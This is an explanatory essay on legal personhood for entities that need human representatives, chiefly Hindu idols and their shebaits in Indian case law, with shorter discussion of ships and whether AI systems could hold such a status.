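# Legal personhood with mandatory human representatives: Hindu idols, ships and artificial intelligence

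## Legal persons that need a human to act for them

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Human beings are legal persons from birth. Companies, universities and states are also legal persons, and lawyers call them "juristic persons". Some legal systems go further. Indian courts treat a consecrated Hindu idol as the owner of the land and money that worshippers dedicate to it, and American admiralty courts, which hear maritime disputes, allow a creditor to sue a ship. Neither an idol nor a ship can sign a lease or instruct a lawyer, so a human has to act for it. A manager called a shebait acts for the idol, and the owner or somebody else with an interest in the ship acts for the ship. Since the 1990s legal scholars have asked whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could have a similar status, and in 2026 a draft bill in Delaware proposed a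 form of company that an AI agent would run.

### Rights, duties, powers and appearances in court

On the usual definition, anyone who holds a single legal right or duty is a legal person. In *Legal Personhood*, the Finnish legal theorist Kurki (2023) finds this too crude. Statutes against cruelty protect animals, and on one leading theory such protections are rights, yet hardly any lawyer would call a cow a legal person. Slaves in the American South could appeal against a criminal conviction, although their owners could sell them. Kurki proposes instead that personhood, like ownership, is a bundle of separable items. These include protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, immunity from being property, standing in court, the power to make contracts and liability for wrongs. Adults and companies have all or nearly all of these items, and marginal cases have a few. Kurki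 concedes that this blurs the line between persons and everything else. The blurring does little harm in the case of idols and ships, since the practical question is which items each of them has.

Four parts of legal personhood matter most for anything that cannot act. A right, in the strict sense, exists when someone else owes the holder a duty. A duty is something the holder must do or must not do. A power (Kurki's word is "competence") is the ability to change a legal position by choosing to, as people do when they sign a contract or waive a debt. Appearing in court means taking part in a case as a party.

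The law often gives an entity rights, duties or the power to act for itself without giving it all three. A newborn who inherits a house owns it and may owe property tax on it, but can neither sell the house nor hire a lawyer. A company owns property, owes debts and sues in its own name, though humans make its decisions. An idol can own land and be a party to a suit about it, but humans take every step in that suit. Antebellum courts convicted slaves of crimes while denying them property, so slaves had legal duties but very few rights.

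A ship can be a defendant in one court but unable to appeal to another. Missouri once allowed creditors to sue a steamboat by name. After one such case reached the state's highest court, someone appealed to the US Supreme Court in the boat's name. In *Steamboat Burns* (1869), the Court refused to hear the appeal because only a human being or an organised group of human beings could bring one, whatever a state statute allowed in the state's own courts. However, a person who had put an interest in the vessel on the record and had conducted its defence in the state's highest court could appeal in that person's own name.

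A statute's wording does not always settle which pieces of legal personhood an entity has. Virginia's legislature gave small delivery robots on pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and the philosopher David Gunkel takes this literally. Kurki doubts that the robots really hold these rights, because if a driver ran over one, the compensation would presumably go to its owner, and the same statute speaks of bicycles in similar terms.

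### Passive and active legal persons

Kurki divides legal personhood into a passive and an active part. The passive part covers what others owe the person, what the person can own, and the remedies when someone violates those rights. None of it requires the person to do anything, so an infant can have all of it. The active part consists of managing one's rights without a representative and being legally responsible for one's conduct. An adult of sound mind has both parts.

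Children gain the legal power to act for themselves in stages. Under Finland's Act on the Freedom of Religion, a child's custodians decide which religious community the child belongs to. Once the child is 12, the custodians need the child's written consent. From 15, the child may join or leave a community with the custodians' written consent. An adult decides alone.

An infant's duties are hard to fit into this scheme. Many continental lawyers would say that an infant who owns a house owes the tax on it. Kurki objects that nobody expects the infant to do anything. He describes a triangle of child, guardian and "legal platform", which is the set of rights and duties in the child's name. The guardian administers the platform and the child benefits from it. Duties on the platform are "proxy duties", which fall on whoever is guardian at the time and pass to the next guardian. The older view still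 has some merit, because the tax comes out of the child's money. When an entity cannot act, someone else must perform its duties, but its own property usually pays for them.

Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that a purely passive person must have "ultimate value", meaning that it matters for its own sake and not only because of its worth to somebody else. In his view idols lack this value, so he denies that they are legal persons, whatever a court or legislature declares, and assigns their rights and duties to the human administrator. Gunkel and Jordan Wales disagree, holding that a decision by a competent legal authority is enough for personhood, and Raimo Siltala thinks that a sacred object needs only a guardian or spokesman. Kurki himself allows that a lawyer who sets out the duties of a sacred rock's priests may have to assume that the rock has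 a will. Similarly, a judge in India who must decide whether a sale of temple land was valid has to treat the idol as the owner. Kurki's objection would not change the judgment, though he is right that a human being holds all the powers.

### What the distinction implies for AI

An AI system that mattered for its own sake, perhaps because it could suffer, could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant or a comatose patient, with a human to manage its affairs. A few protections would not make it a legal person. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots, and concludes that the robots would have rights, as animals do, without being legal persons. They would probably become persons if nobody could own them and prosecutors treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

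An AI system without ultimate value cannot be a passive person on this account, because it has no welfare for a guardian to protect. It could only be an active legal person, by bearing legal duties or managing a platform. Kurki's example is a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. An AI system that ran the foundation could hold rights as its administrator, to serve a purpose that humans had chosen. If the foundation replaced the system after five years, the system would lose those rights.

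Putting an AI system in charge of a bank's subsidiary would not be enough either. Kurki would class the subsidiary as an extension of the bank as long as the bank could end the arrangement at will. He compares it to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave could trade with and that the master could take back. He would call the AI system a legal person only if no owner could revoke its control. He adds that a legal system would probably commit a moral error by protecting such an entity once it had stopped serving any human purpose.

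If Kurki is right, the idol is a poor model for most AI systems. A system with no welfare of its own would have to qualify through its competence, and the more competent it was, the less it would need a human to act for it. Legislatures may create the status anyway for convenience, as they did with companies. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2026) uses a similar distinction between the "fictional" personhood of corporations and the "non-fictional" personhood of individuals. Kurki now leads a research project that examines whether an AI system might one day serve as the representative rather than be represented, according to the University of Helsinki's *Defining legal agency*.

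### Kinds of representative

A representative is a human or organisation whose acts count in law as acts of, or for, an entity that cannot act alone. Lawyers can choose from several kinds of representative, which differ in whose interests they must serve and who pays for their mistakes.

| Representative | Must serve | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The principal, who appoints the agent and gives instructions | The principal, if the agent had authority; otherwise usually the agent |
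| Trustee | The beneficiaries, or a charitable purpose | The trustee, who can recover proper expenses from the trust property |
| Guardian | The child or other ward | The ward's property, for proper dealings; the guardian, for a breach of duty |
| Company director | The company | The company, towards outsiders; the director, towards the company, for a breach of duty |
| Next friend | The party to the lawsuit | In England, the next friend pays any costs order against a claimant, with a possible right to repayment from the claimant's assets |

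Agency requires a principal who can choose and instruct an agent. Infants and idols can do neither, so someone must already hold an office other than agent before anyone can hire an agent for them.

A trust avoids the difficulty by making the trustee the legal owner. In common-law countries, trustees often hold a child's property, whereas civil-law countries tend to make the child the owner and have a guardian manage the property. A trustee takes on more risk, because at common law a trustee who signs a contract is personally a party to it and must pay even if the trust fund runs out of money. Statutes in many US states now soften this rule.

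Directors are in a safer position, because their acts normally count as the company's. Lord Hoffmann said in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission* (1995) that there is "in fact no such thing as the company as such", only rules that determine whose acts count as the company's. These rules can also cover employees well below board level. In *Meridian*, two investment managers had used their employer's money to help outsiders take over a New Zealand company. The judges counted one manager's knowledge as the employer's, and so found that the employer had broken its duty to disclose the shareholding, although its board knew nothing of the purchase.

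Rules that treat a director's acts as the company's own would be absurd if they also protected a director who had defrauded the company. When the company sues its director for fraud, the director cannot reply that the fraud was the company's own act. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bilta (UK) Ltd v Nazir (No 2)* (2015), Lord Sumption favoured applying the rules regardless of context, subject to an exception for breach of duty, which Oxford Law Blogs (2021) discusses.

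A next friend has the narrowest role of the five. The encyclopedia entry *Next Friend* describes an officer of the court who is not a party to the lawsuit, serves only until it ends and has no control over the represented person's property. Under Rule 17(c) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (University of Iowa, *Title IV. Parties (Rules 17-25)*), a guardian or similar fiduciary may sue for a child, and a next friend may do so if the child has no appointed representative. English courts now use the term "litigation friend". Child Law Advice's *Litigation friends* adds that this person should find out what the child wants, which nobody could do for a ship.

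### Three questions for every arrangement

For any of these entities, how the arrangement works depends on who bears the duties, who speaks for the entity, and who intervenes when the speaker has a conflict of interest.

A legal person's duties raise the questions of which human must perform them and whose property can be used to pay if nobody does. A guardian files a child's tax return, but the tax comes out of the child's money. A trustee may have to file the return and also pay the tax personally.

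People can dispute who speaks for a legal person even when that person is an adult human. Ronald Simmons, sentenced to death in Arkansas, refused to appeal, and Jonas Whitmore, another death row prisoner, tried to appeal for him as next friend. The US Supreme Court rejected the attempt in *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990) because Simmons was competent and had made his choice. Under *Whitmore*, a next friend must explain why the real party cannot appear and must be "truly dedicated" to that party's best interests. An idol or a ship plainly cannot appear for itself, but dedication is much harder to establish because neither can contradict a person who professes it.

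The people closest to the entity, who are the obvious choice to speak for it, often have conflicts of interest. When Rhode Island's Child Advocate looked for adults to sue the state on behalf of foster children, those with close connections to the children either had potential conflicts or declined to take part. In *Sam M. v. Carcieri* (2010), the First Circuit let adults without such close connections bring the case.

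English procedure has more safeguards. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 21*, a litigation friend must have no interest adverse to the child's, and the court can remove one friend and appoint another. A settlement of the child's claim is invalid until the court approves it. Steps taken in the case before the child has a litigation friend have no effect unless the court orders otherwise.

Most represented persons can eventually deal with a bad representative themselves. A principal can dismiss an agent, and shareholders can vote out a director. A litigation friend's appointment ends when the child turns 18, unless the child lacks the capacity to conduct the case. An idol or a ship can never act for itself, so someone else has to notice the conflict and have standing to bring it before a judge.

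## How a Hindu idol becomes a legal person and what it can own and owe

The legal status of Hindu idols comes mostly from court decisions, many of them from the colonial period. In 1869 the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from British India, held that an estate devoted to a deity's worship belonged to the deity, and that the woman in charge of it was only its manager. Lawyers call property dedicated to an idol "debutter". *Understanding The Misunderstood* (Shrivastava and Tiwari, 2021) traces the case law from that decision to the present.

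### Consecration and dedication

A founder who wants an idol to own land normally asks priests to consecrate the image and gives up the land for its worship. The consecration rite, *pran pratishtha*, invites the deity into the image. The founder may also perform a ritual for the gift, declaring an intention (*sankalpa*) and then renouncing the property (*utsarga*). Courts treat these ceremonies as evidence of what the founder intended.

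The founder does not need a trustee. English law would make a trustee the legal owner, but in the Dakor temple case, reported in 1888, the Bombay High Court held that Hindu law allows a donor to state a religious purpose and endow it. The judges compared the result to charitable foundations in Roman law, where a person who dedicated property to the poor or the sick created a new owner, the poorhouse or hospital, by that act alone.

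In *Shriomani Gurudwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar vs. Shri Som Nath Dass & Ors*, Justice Misra (2000) wrote for the Supreme Court of India that dedicated property never returns to the donor. He added that an endowment is valid even if the founder names no manager, since a court can appoint one. An idol can therefore own land even when nobody has authority to act for it.

### The image, the god or the donor's purpose

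Judges agree that the property belongs to the idol, but they have disagreed about what "the idol" is. If it is the stone or metal image, the legal person ceases to exist when somebody destroys the image. A court that treats the god as the legal person may have to decide what the god wants.

Writing for the Supreme Court in *Yogendra Nath Naskar vs Commissioner Of Income-Tax, Calcutta*, Justice Ramaswami (1969) rejected both views. He called the idea that the image becomes a legal person at its consecration "an exploded theory", and he held that no god or supernatural being can be a person in law. He relied partly on old Sanskrit commentaries. Sabara Swami had written that people speak of a "village of the gods" only figuratively, because an owner is someone who can use a thing as he wishes, and a god does not use the village. Ramaswami accepted that a worshipper may well believe the idol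 embodies a personal god, but he thought this belief was no concern of the law.

The remaining candidate is the donor's purpose. In a Calcutta case of 1910, Chief Justice Lawrence Jenkins said that the "pious purpose" receives the gift and that setting up an image is only the way to carry the purpose out. This avoids theology, but a purpose can hardly own property, as the judge B. K. Mukherjea conceded in his treatise on Hindu religious trusts. He proposed a compromise in which a material object that symbolises the purpose could be treated as a legal person and the owner. Ramaswami adopted this view, so in Indian law the person is the idol as the embodiment of the donor's religious purpose.

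Some later judgments use more religious language. The report of the 1999 Supreme Court case *R.J. Deities v. State* summarises the reasoning partly in terms of an all-powerful, formless God whose presence does not depend on a particular image. Which account a judge prefers makes little difference in most land disputes, because the image, the god and the purpose all identify the same owner. The choice matters when there is no image, or when somebody claims that the deity has wishes of its own.

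The purpose theory also affects who is treated as benefiting from an idol's property. Sheo Ghulam, a childless Hindu, built a temple in the village of Bhadesia between 1914 and 1916, installed an idol of Radhakrishna and left it all his land. After he and his widow died, his nephew ran the temple and insisted that it was private. A distant relative sued to establish that any Hindu could worship there. In *Deoki Nandan v. Murlidhar* (1956), the Supreme Court of India held that the idol owned the land only "in an ideal sense", because it could not use, enjoy, sell or protect it, and that the true beneficiaries were the worshippers.

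Whether the temple was public or private therefore depended on which worshippers Ghulam intended it for. His will recorded that he had no sons. It gave the management to a committee of four, two of them unrelated to him and from another caste, and it warned his relatives not to claim the property. The Supreme Court inferred that he had little regard for his relatives and had not endowed the temple for them. It reversed three lower courts that had found for the nephew. If Ghulam had dedicated the property to a family idol, only the family would have had a right to worship.

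An idol owns property but has no beneficial interest in it. Kurki objects that idols have no value of their own. The judges in *Deoki Nandan* said something similar, but they still regarded the idol as a person. They saw personhood as a way to keep the property together for the worshippers, who are too many, and change too often, to hold it themselves.

### Which things qualify

A case about the Sikh scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, tested whether legal personhood extends beyond idols. In the 1920s officials in the princely state of Patiala registered some village land in the scripture's name. Villagers had told them that their forefathers gave the land to provide food and shelter for travellers, and that the family in charge had put it in their own names and neglected the travellers. Decades later the family's descendants argued that the registration was void because a book cannot own land.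 Most of the High Court judges who heard the case agreed.

Those judges worried that if the scripture were a person, every printed copy would be one too, and that the temple and the scripture would be two persons in one building. They also objected that Sikhism rejects idol worship. Justice Misra replied that a copy becomes a legal person only when it is installed in a gurdwara (a Sikh temple) or another recognised public place. He reasoned that the gurdwara is sacred because the scripture is there, so the two form a single person, and that Hindu law already allowed two deities at one site to be separate persons anyway. The scripture did not have to resemble an idol, he said, because Sikhs have revered it as a living Guru since the tenth and last human Guru named it his successor. In his view, Christians, Muslims and Hindus do not revere the Bible, the Quran or the Gita in that way, so his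 reasoning does not extend to those books.

Under his test, an object of religious endowment becomes a legal person when the community recognises it as one, and courts do not ask whether the belief is true. A copy of a book that the community recognises in this way can therefore own land, unlike an identical copy in a shop.

Misra went further and said that an idol, too, is a person only if it stands in a public place for the public at large. This is hard to reconcile with the older cases. *Deoki Nandan* treats the endowment of a family idol as private but real, and the two deities in the case Ramaswami decided stood on land next to the donor's house. Misra's remark is probably too broad, and he did not need it to decide a case about a scripture in a gurdwara.

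In the dispute over Ayodhya, Hindus claimed a site of 1,500 square yards as the birthplace of the god Ram, and Muslims claimed it as the site of the Babri Masjid, a mosque that stood there until it was destroyed in 1992. The plaintiffs in one of the five lawsuits were the deity and the birthplace itself, with a human next friend acting for them. In 2019 the Supreme Court of India accepted the deity, but not the land, as a legal person. Nobody had produced a deed of dedication, but the Court found that several centuries of worship were enough to show the purpose of the dedication. It called the idol "merely a question of form" and said the deity's legal personality would survive the idol's loss.

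The judges refused to treat the land as a person. If the birthplace were a person, the devotees' faith, rather than any rule of property law, would at once defeat every competing claim to own it. A deity with legal personality still has to prove its title like any other litigant. The deity's side won the site on evidence of possession and worship, and the court ordered the government to give the Muslim side five acres elsewhere in compensation for the loss of the mosque. The refusal seems right only if one accepts the court's premise that personhood should help to organise claims to property without settling them in advance.

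In July 2026 the Allahabad High Court considered a gift to a deity whose idol nobody had installed. In a 1949 deed, Kedar Nath Mishra gave land in Mirzapur to Kailash Nath Agrawal on the condition that an idol of Ram would stand there. Agrawal was to manage the land, and neither he nor his descendants could keep its income or change its ownership. The family built no temple. By their own account, they put up a cold store and houses in 1967 and had been selling plots since 2000. Several devotees sued in Ram's name to remove them.

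In *Murti Shri Ram Chandra Ji Virajman And 6 Others versus Ashish*, Justice Kumar-X (2026) dismissed the plaintiffs' appeal. He held that without an installed and consecrated idol, there was no legal person to own the land or bring the suit, and that devotion to Ram gave the plaintiffs no right to interfere with private property. In 2022, the same High Court had found instead that the deed created a valid endowment and that the land belonged to the deity. Kumar-X explained that the court was then deciding only whether to dismiss the case before trial, so it had to assume the plaintiffs' account of the facts was true.

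The ruling fits poorly with the purpose theory. If an image is only a means of carrying out the purpose, as Jenkins thought, the missing idol suggests that the manager failed, not that there was never an owner. The ruling also rewarded the family that had held the land without meeting the condition. Justice Misra had counted similar neglect against the family in the Sikh case. But the land in that case had been in the scripture's name for some forty years before anyone objected, while the official records in Mirzapur named the Agrawals.

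Kumar-X had a second ground, which is easier to defend. Following a 1941 decision, he held that words of dedication in a deed are not enough if the donor's real aim was only to restrict sales or keep property in a family. Mishra's deed did not provide for a priest or daily worship, and its ban on selling was void under general property law. Kumar-X concluded that Mishra had made an ordinary private gift. This reasoning also explains the contrast with Ayodhya, where people had worshipped for centuries, while nobody had worshipped in Mirzapur. Later judges may not give much weight to what he said about idols, because he found that the appeal raised no substantial question of law and discussed the arguments only briefly.

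### Debts and taxes

An idol can own land, rents, money and the offerings that worshippers leave in front of it. It can sue, be sued and owe money. In 1875 the Privy Council considered whether creditors could collect from a temple's lands after the shebait, or manager, who had borrowed the money was gone. As Shrivastava and Tiwari recount, it held that court judgments for debts properly incurred in the idol's service bind later shebaits, because each of them represents the same property. The debt therefore stays with the idol's estate, although the loan must be in proportion to an actual need.

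Managers have sometimes asserted or denied the idol's ownership as it suited them. In 1861 the hereditary attendants of the Dakor temple asked the Bombay government to exempt the offerings from income tax, arguing that the offerings belonged to the idol. Later they claimed the same offerings as their own absolute property. The High Court held them to their earlier position and ordered the recovery of whatever they had misappropriated.

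A century later the question of whether a deity could be taxed reached the Supreme Court. Ram Kristo Naskar had left property to two deities by a will of 1899 and made his two adopted sons the shebaits. For years the tax office charged the sons as trustees. In the early 1950s they objected, correctly under Hindu law, that there was no trust, and they won. The tax office then assessed the deities as "individuals" and sent the demand to the shebaits. In the Calcutta High Court, Justice Mukharji (1963) began his judgment in *Commissioner Of Income Tax vs Jogendra Nath Naskar And Anr* by remarking that gods in India "are criticised as tax-dodgers", though the shebaits were said to be the real culprits.

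The surviving son argued in the Supreme Court that an "individual" in the Income Tax Act of 1922 had to be a human being. His counsel pointed out that the Act of 1961 lists individuals and "every artificial juridical person" as separate kinds of taxpayer. This was a reasonable point, because the separate entry suggests that "individual" did not already cover deities. Ramaswami instead read the 1961 Act as Parliament's explanation of what the older Act had always meant. His reading rested on a simpler argument that if the law lets a deity own property, collect rent and defend its title in court, there is no reason in principle to exempt its income from tax. The dispute over "individual" no longer matters, because the 1961 Act names artificial persons expressly.

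The shebaits have to deal with the tax office, but the tax is a charge on the deity's income, as a child's tax comes out of the child's money. A legislature can also add duties by using broad wording. Shrivastava and Tiwari note that India's draft data protection bill of 2019 applied to any "juristic entity", which on its face would include an idol whose temple keeps records of donors.

### Constitutional rights and the Sabarimala case

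All of these rights and duties belong to private law or tax law. In 2018 lawyers argued in the Supreme Court that a deity also has constitutional rights. The temple at Sabarimala in Kerala did not admit women between the ages of 10 and 50, and defenders of the rule connected it with the vow of celibacy taken by the temple's deity, Ayyappan. A group called People for Dharma joined the case to defend the rule. Its counsel, J. Sai Deepak, argued that Ayyappan was a person under the Constitution and, as the owner of the temple, could decide who came in. Deepak also argued that Ayyappan had a right to follow his own religious path under Article 25, which protects freedom of religion, and a right to privacy under Article 21 that covered his celibacy.

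The court struck down the exclusion by four votes to one. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud wrote that a deity might be a legal person for some limited purposes, but that did not mean it had constitutional rights. Article 26, which lets religious denominations run their own affairs, protects groups of people, not deities. Even if Ayyappan had rights under these articles, they could not override the women's right to be free from exclusion. Justice Indu Malhotra, who dissented, would have upheld the rule as an essential practice of the worshippers, and she did not rely on rights of the deity.

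Shrivastava and Tiwari think Chandrachud was wrong. The Constitution gives several rights to every "person" without defining the word, and refers readers to the General Clauses Act of 1897, which says that "person" includes companies and associations. The word "includes" leaves the list open, so they see room for deities, which courts have recognised as persons for well over a century.

Their reading of the text is possible, but a court cannot tell from an open list what to add to it. The purpose theory is a more serious difficulty. If the legal person is a donor's purpose in material form, and no god can be a person in law, then that person has no celibacy to protect and no religion to follow. The claim about property is stronger because deities do own temples, but they own them for the benefit of the worshippers, including the women who wanted to enter.

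In November 2019, the court left petitions to review the 2018 Sabarimala judgment undecided and referred to a larger bench seven broader questions about religious freedom, including how Articles 25 and 26 relate to the right to equality. Nine judges heard argument for 16 days and reserved judgment on 14 May 2026. On 1 October, the Hindustan Times' *Justice Nagarathna first judge to start writing Sabarimala reference verdict* (2026) reported that one of them had begun to draft an opinion. In late November, Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December* reported that the verdict was likely by 18 December 2026. The bench could answer the seven questions without deciding whether a deity has constitutional rights, in which case Chandrachud's brief answer would remain the main judicial statement on the point.

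## How a shebait acts for an idol

A shebait collects an idol's rents, pays for its worship, repairs the temple and goes to court on its behalf. In return, the shebait usually takes a share of the income, and the position normally passes to heirs like a house or a farm. A shebait therefore partly resembles a guardian, a trustee and an owner. How closely the shebait resembles each affects what happens to the idol's land when a shebait borrows, sells or dies.

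### Appointment and inheritance

The founder of an endowment can choose the first shebait and decide how later ones are chosen. If the founder leaves no instructions, the office goes to the founder's heirs, unless custom gives it to someone else. *Bhabatarini Debi v. Ashalata Debi And Ors*, a Privy Council decision, describes an 1870 case in which a founder had made his sister the shebait and told each shebait to name the next. The sister died without naming anyone. Her husband's brother claimed the office as her heir, but the judges held that it went back to the founder's heirs, and the founder's widows kept it.

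The leading account of the legal nature of a shebait's office comes from a family dispute in Calcutta. In 1934 a widow, Nitto Sundari, and her adopted son, Mrityunjoy Mullick, gave a house and other property to an idol. Their deed made her shebait for life, followed by Mrityunjoy, then his wife Kiranbala, then his heirs, and gave the shebait 25% of the net income. Kiranbala died in January 1942. Mrityunjoy remarried and died that July, leaving his second wife, Angurbala, and an infant son, Debabrata. Angurbala claimed a share of the office under a 1937 Act that gave a widow the same share of her husband's property as a son. Debabrata's lawyers argued that the legislature could not have meant the Act to cover such an unusual kind of property.

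In *Angurbala Mullick v. Debabrata Mullick* (1951), the Supreme Court of India made Angurbala joint shebait with her stepson. Justice Mukherjea wrote that office and property, duty and personal interest, are "mixed up and blended together" in the shebait's position. The shebait owes duties to the endowment but usually takes part of its income, and even an unpaid shebait has some right in the property. The office therefore counted as "property" under the Hindu Women's Rights to Property Act 1937. Angurbala would have won even if the court had read "property" more narrowly, because succession to the office follows the general law of inheritance, which the Act had changed.

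Inheritance gives a family a reason to keep the endowment productive, but nobody checks whether the heir can do the job. Debabrata was a child who needed a representative himself, and he would have become the idol's sole representative if he had won.

The office of shebait is a restricted kind of property. The Supreme Court called it "peculiar and anomalous" in *Kalipada Chakraborti and Another v. Palani Bala Devi and Others* (1953) and declined to class it with land. A shebait cannot sell the office. According to the Calcutta High Court (1951), a transfer is valid only if the shebait gives up every right in the office, so that the next in line succeeds early. Judges have made an exception where the transfer benefited the idol. In *Hari Das Bundopadhya Vs Khetter Chunder Ghose and Others*, a family could not pay for the worship out of the land's income, and all its members agreed to hand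 the idol and its land to people who could. The judges held that the arrangement bound later shebaits.

### How a shebait differs from a trustee and a priest

Unlike an English trustee, a shebait does not own the property they manage. The Privy Council explained why in *Vidya Varuthi Thirtha vs Balusami Ayyar* (1921), a case about a *math*, or Hindu monastery. In 1891 the head of the monastery had granted a near relative a permanent lease of some of its land for 24 rupees a year. Later holders of the lease relied on a rule in Indian law that gave people twelve years to sue for the return of trust property that a trustee had transferred for value. The rule could protect the leaseholders only if the head of the monastery was a trustee.

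Ameer Ali, who gave the judgment, held that the time limit applied to property conveyed in trust. A Hindu donor conveys property to the idol or the institution, not to the shebait or the head of a monastery, who holds it as a manager. Ameer Ali warned against reading Hindu law in the light of ideas "borrowed from abroad", and noted that the legislature had deliberately left religious endowments out of the Indian Trusts Act of 1882.

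In that case, the label affected whether the monastery could still recover its land, but it has less effect on the manager's duties. Ameer Ali added that a shebait is answerable for maladministration, as a trustee "in the general sense" would be. Granting a permanent lease at a fixed rent is an example of maladministration, because the rent can never rise. Shrivastava and Tiwari recount that the Privy Council had already treated such a lease as a breach of duty in 1869.

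A temple priest, or *pujari*, has a weaker position than a shebait, although priests often live off temple land and sometimes run the temple. Officials in Madhya Pradesh had received complaints since the 1960s that priests were registering temple land in their own names and selling or mortgaging it. The state ordered the removal of priests' names from the land records and had the Collector, a district official, recorded as manager. An association of 251 priests challenged the orders, arguing that land statutes had made the priests owners. A High Court judge sided with the association, saying that nobody could expect a Collector to manage temple property well.

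The state won in the Supreme Court in *State of Madhya Pradesh v. Pujari Utthan Avam Kalyan Samiti* (2021), where Justice Hemant Gupta found nothing illegal in the orders. He reviewed decisions in which judges had held that such a priest receives land in return for service. The government could take the land back if the priest stopped serving, and the priest could not sell, mortgage or lease it. In one of those cases the grant ended with the priest's death.

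The older decisions also describe the priest as a "manager", which blurs the line between priest and shebait. A shebait can pass the office to heirs and can sometimes bind the idol's estate to a debt, but these priests could do neither. Someone who wants control of a temple therefore has good reason to claim to be more than its priest. In *Shri Ram Mandir Indore v. State of Madhya Pradesh and Others* (2019), the lower courts had found that two successive incumbents were only priests of a public temple, not its managers. The state relied on that case before the Madhya Pradesh High Court (2020) to argue that priests have no right to manage a public temple's property.

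### Legal necessity

Generally, nobody can sell or give away property dedicated to an idol. But temples need repairs and idols get sued, so a shebait must sometimes use that property to raise money. Judges took the test for such transactions from the law on children's estates.

In *Hunooman Persaud*, decided by the Privy Council in 1856, a widow had mortgaged her infant son's estate to pay overdue land revenue. The government might otherwise have confiscated the land, according to Legal Vidhiya's *Hunoomanpersuad Pandey v. Mussumat Babooee Munraj Koonweree*. The son challenged the mortgage when he came of age. Lord Justice Knight Bruce said that a child's manager could charge the estate only in case of need or for the estate's benefit, and had to act as a prudent owner would.

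His judgment also protected honest lenders. A lender had to consider the pressure on the estate at the time, but not the bad management that had caused it, unless the lender had taken part in it. A lender who made reasonable inquiries and honestly believed the loan was needed was safe even if the manager then spent the money on something else.

The Privy Council applied this reasoning to idols in *Prosunno Kumari Debya And Anr v. Golab Chand Baboo* in 1875. A shebait known as Rajah Baboo had spent the idol's income on his own pleasures. He then borrowed 4,000 rupees for worship and temple repairs, and another 2,700 partly to pay for a lawsuit over the idol's land. The lender sued and won both times. Rajah Baboo responded by appointing his wife and nephew shebaits in his place, and they asked the courts to release the land from the debts.

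Sir Montague Smith refused, reasoning that nobody would lend to an idol in need if a shebait could escape a debt by handing over the office. He said courts should first check that the earlier judgments involved no fraud or collusion and that the judges had properly tried the question of need. He also noted that the lender was collecting only from the rents and profits. Nobody had asked him to decide whether a creditor could have the land itself sold, or whether some of the income had to be kept for worship.

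The rule can also cover a loan that pays off older loans. In *Niladri Sahu v. Mahant Chaturbhuj Das And Ors* (1926), the head of a monastery at Puri had borrowed at high interest from 1891, partly to build lodgings for rich pilgrims. The buildings cost only 9,337 rupees, but by 1906 he owed 25,000. He borrowed that sum from a new lender at half the old rate and mortgaged the endowment's land. When the lender sued, the monastery head argued that the loan had been unnecessary, pleaded illness and refused to produce his accounts. Lord Atkinson observed that illness did not prevent him from producing them.

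The Indian courts had found no necessity for the loan, because the monastery could have managed without the lodgings. Lord Atkinson held that they had looked at the wrong cause. The head borrowed in 1906 to reduce the crushing interest on the old debts, and that was a real need whether or not the building scheme was justified.

This approach keeps worship going and lets idols obtain credit. But a shebait who wastes the idol's income can create a genuine emergency, then borrow against the idol's future income to meet it. The idol loses the money twice unless somebody recovers it from the shebait.

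A sale is harder to justify than a loan because the idol loses the asset for good. In 1942 an idol's manager in Kanpur sold one of its houses for 10,000 rupees, saying that it was dilapidated and that he would buy a better one. In *Behari Lal vs Thakur Radha Ballabh Ji And Anr* (1959), the judges of the Allahabad High Court rejected his reasons because the house still earned about 45 rupees a month, the idol could afford the repairs, and 10,000 rupees would have bought only a smaller house. They also agreed with the trial judge that the price was below market value. The trial judge had ordered the house returned on condition that the idol's side repaid the 10,000 rupees.

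Judges have disagreed about what counts as a benefit to the estate. Some thought a transaction had to be defensive, such as protecting land from flooding or paying to defend a hostile lawsuit. The Allahabad judges preferred a wider test, which was whether a prudent owner would have made the transaction. Other judges have used the same principle to approve the sale of a house that a city had ordered demolished, and the exchange of badly placed land for better. The wider test suits an endowment that may last for centuries, since a manager limited to defensive transactions would have to keep poor investments, but it also makes it easier for a shebait to excuse careless decisions.

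### A loan of 1,000,000 rupees

Suppose a shebait borrows 1,000,000 rupees for temple repairs and promises to repay it personally as well as from the idol's income. The shebait spends 700,000 on repairs that the temple urgently needs and cannot pay for out of income, and keeps the other 300,000. The figures exclude interest.

If the lender made no inquiries, the claim against the idol depends on what the idol actually needed. The lender can prove a need for 700,000 and recover that much from the idol's rents. The other 300,000 is the shebait's own debt. Lord Atkinson considered a similar division in *Niladri Sahu*. He thought proper accounts would probably have shown how much of the borrowing was spent on buildings and how much on worship, so that the lender could at least have recovered the amount spent on worship.

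Some judges have stated a stricter rule, under which a lender who asked no questions cannot recover anything from a child's estate. Under that rule, the shebait would owe the whole 1,000,000 and the idol would get its repairs without paying for them. Dividing the loan seems fairer, since a prudent owner would have paid for those repairs.

Now suppose the lender inspected the temple, saw a builder's estimate for 1,000,000 and checked that the idol's income could not cover it. If the lender also had no reason to suspect the shebait, it can recover the full 1,000,000 from the idol's income, and the idol has a claim against the shebait for the 300,000.

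| | Lender made no inquiries | Lender made proper inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Lender can recover from the idol's income | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Lender can recover only from the shebait | 300,000 | 0 |
| Idol can recover from the shebait | 0 | 300,000 |

If the shebait has money, the idol ends up paying 700,000 whether the lender was careful or careless. If the shebait is bankrupt, a careless lender bears the loss of the missing 300,000, but the idol bears it if the lender was careful. A careful lender therefore passes the risk of a dishonest shebait to the idol, which had no way of checking on the shebait. Inquiries would not protect a lender who knew that the shebait meant to keep part of the money.

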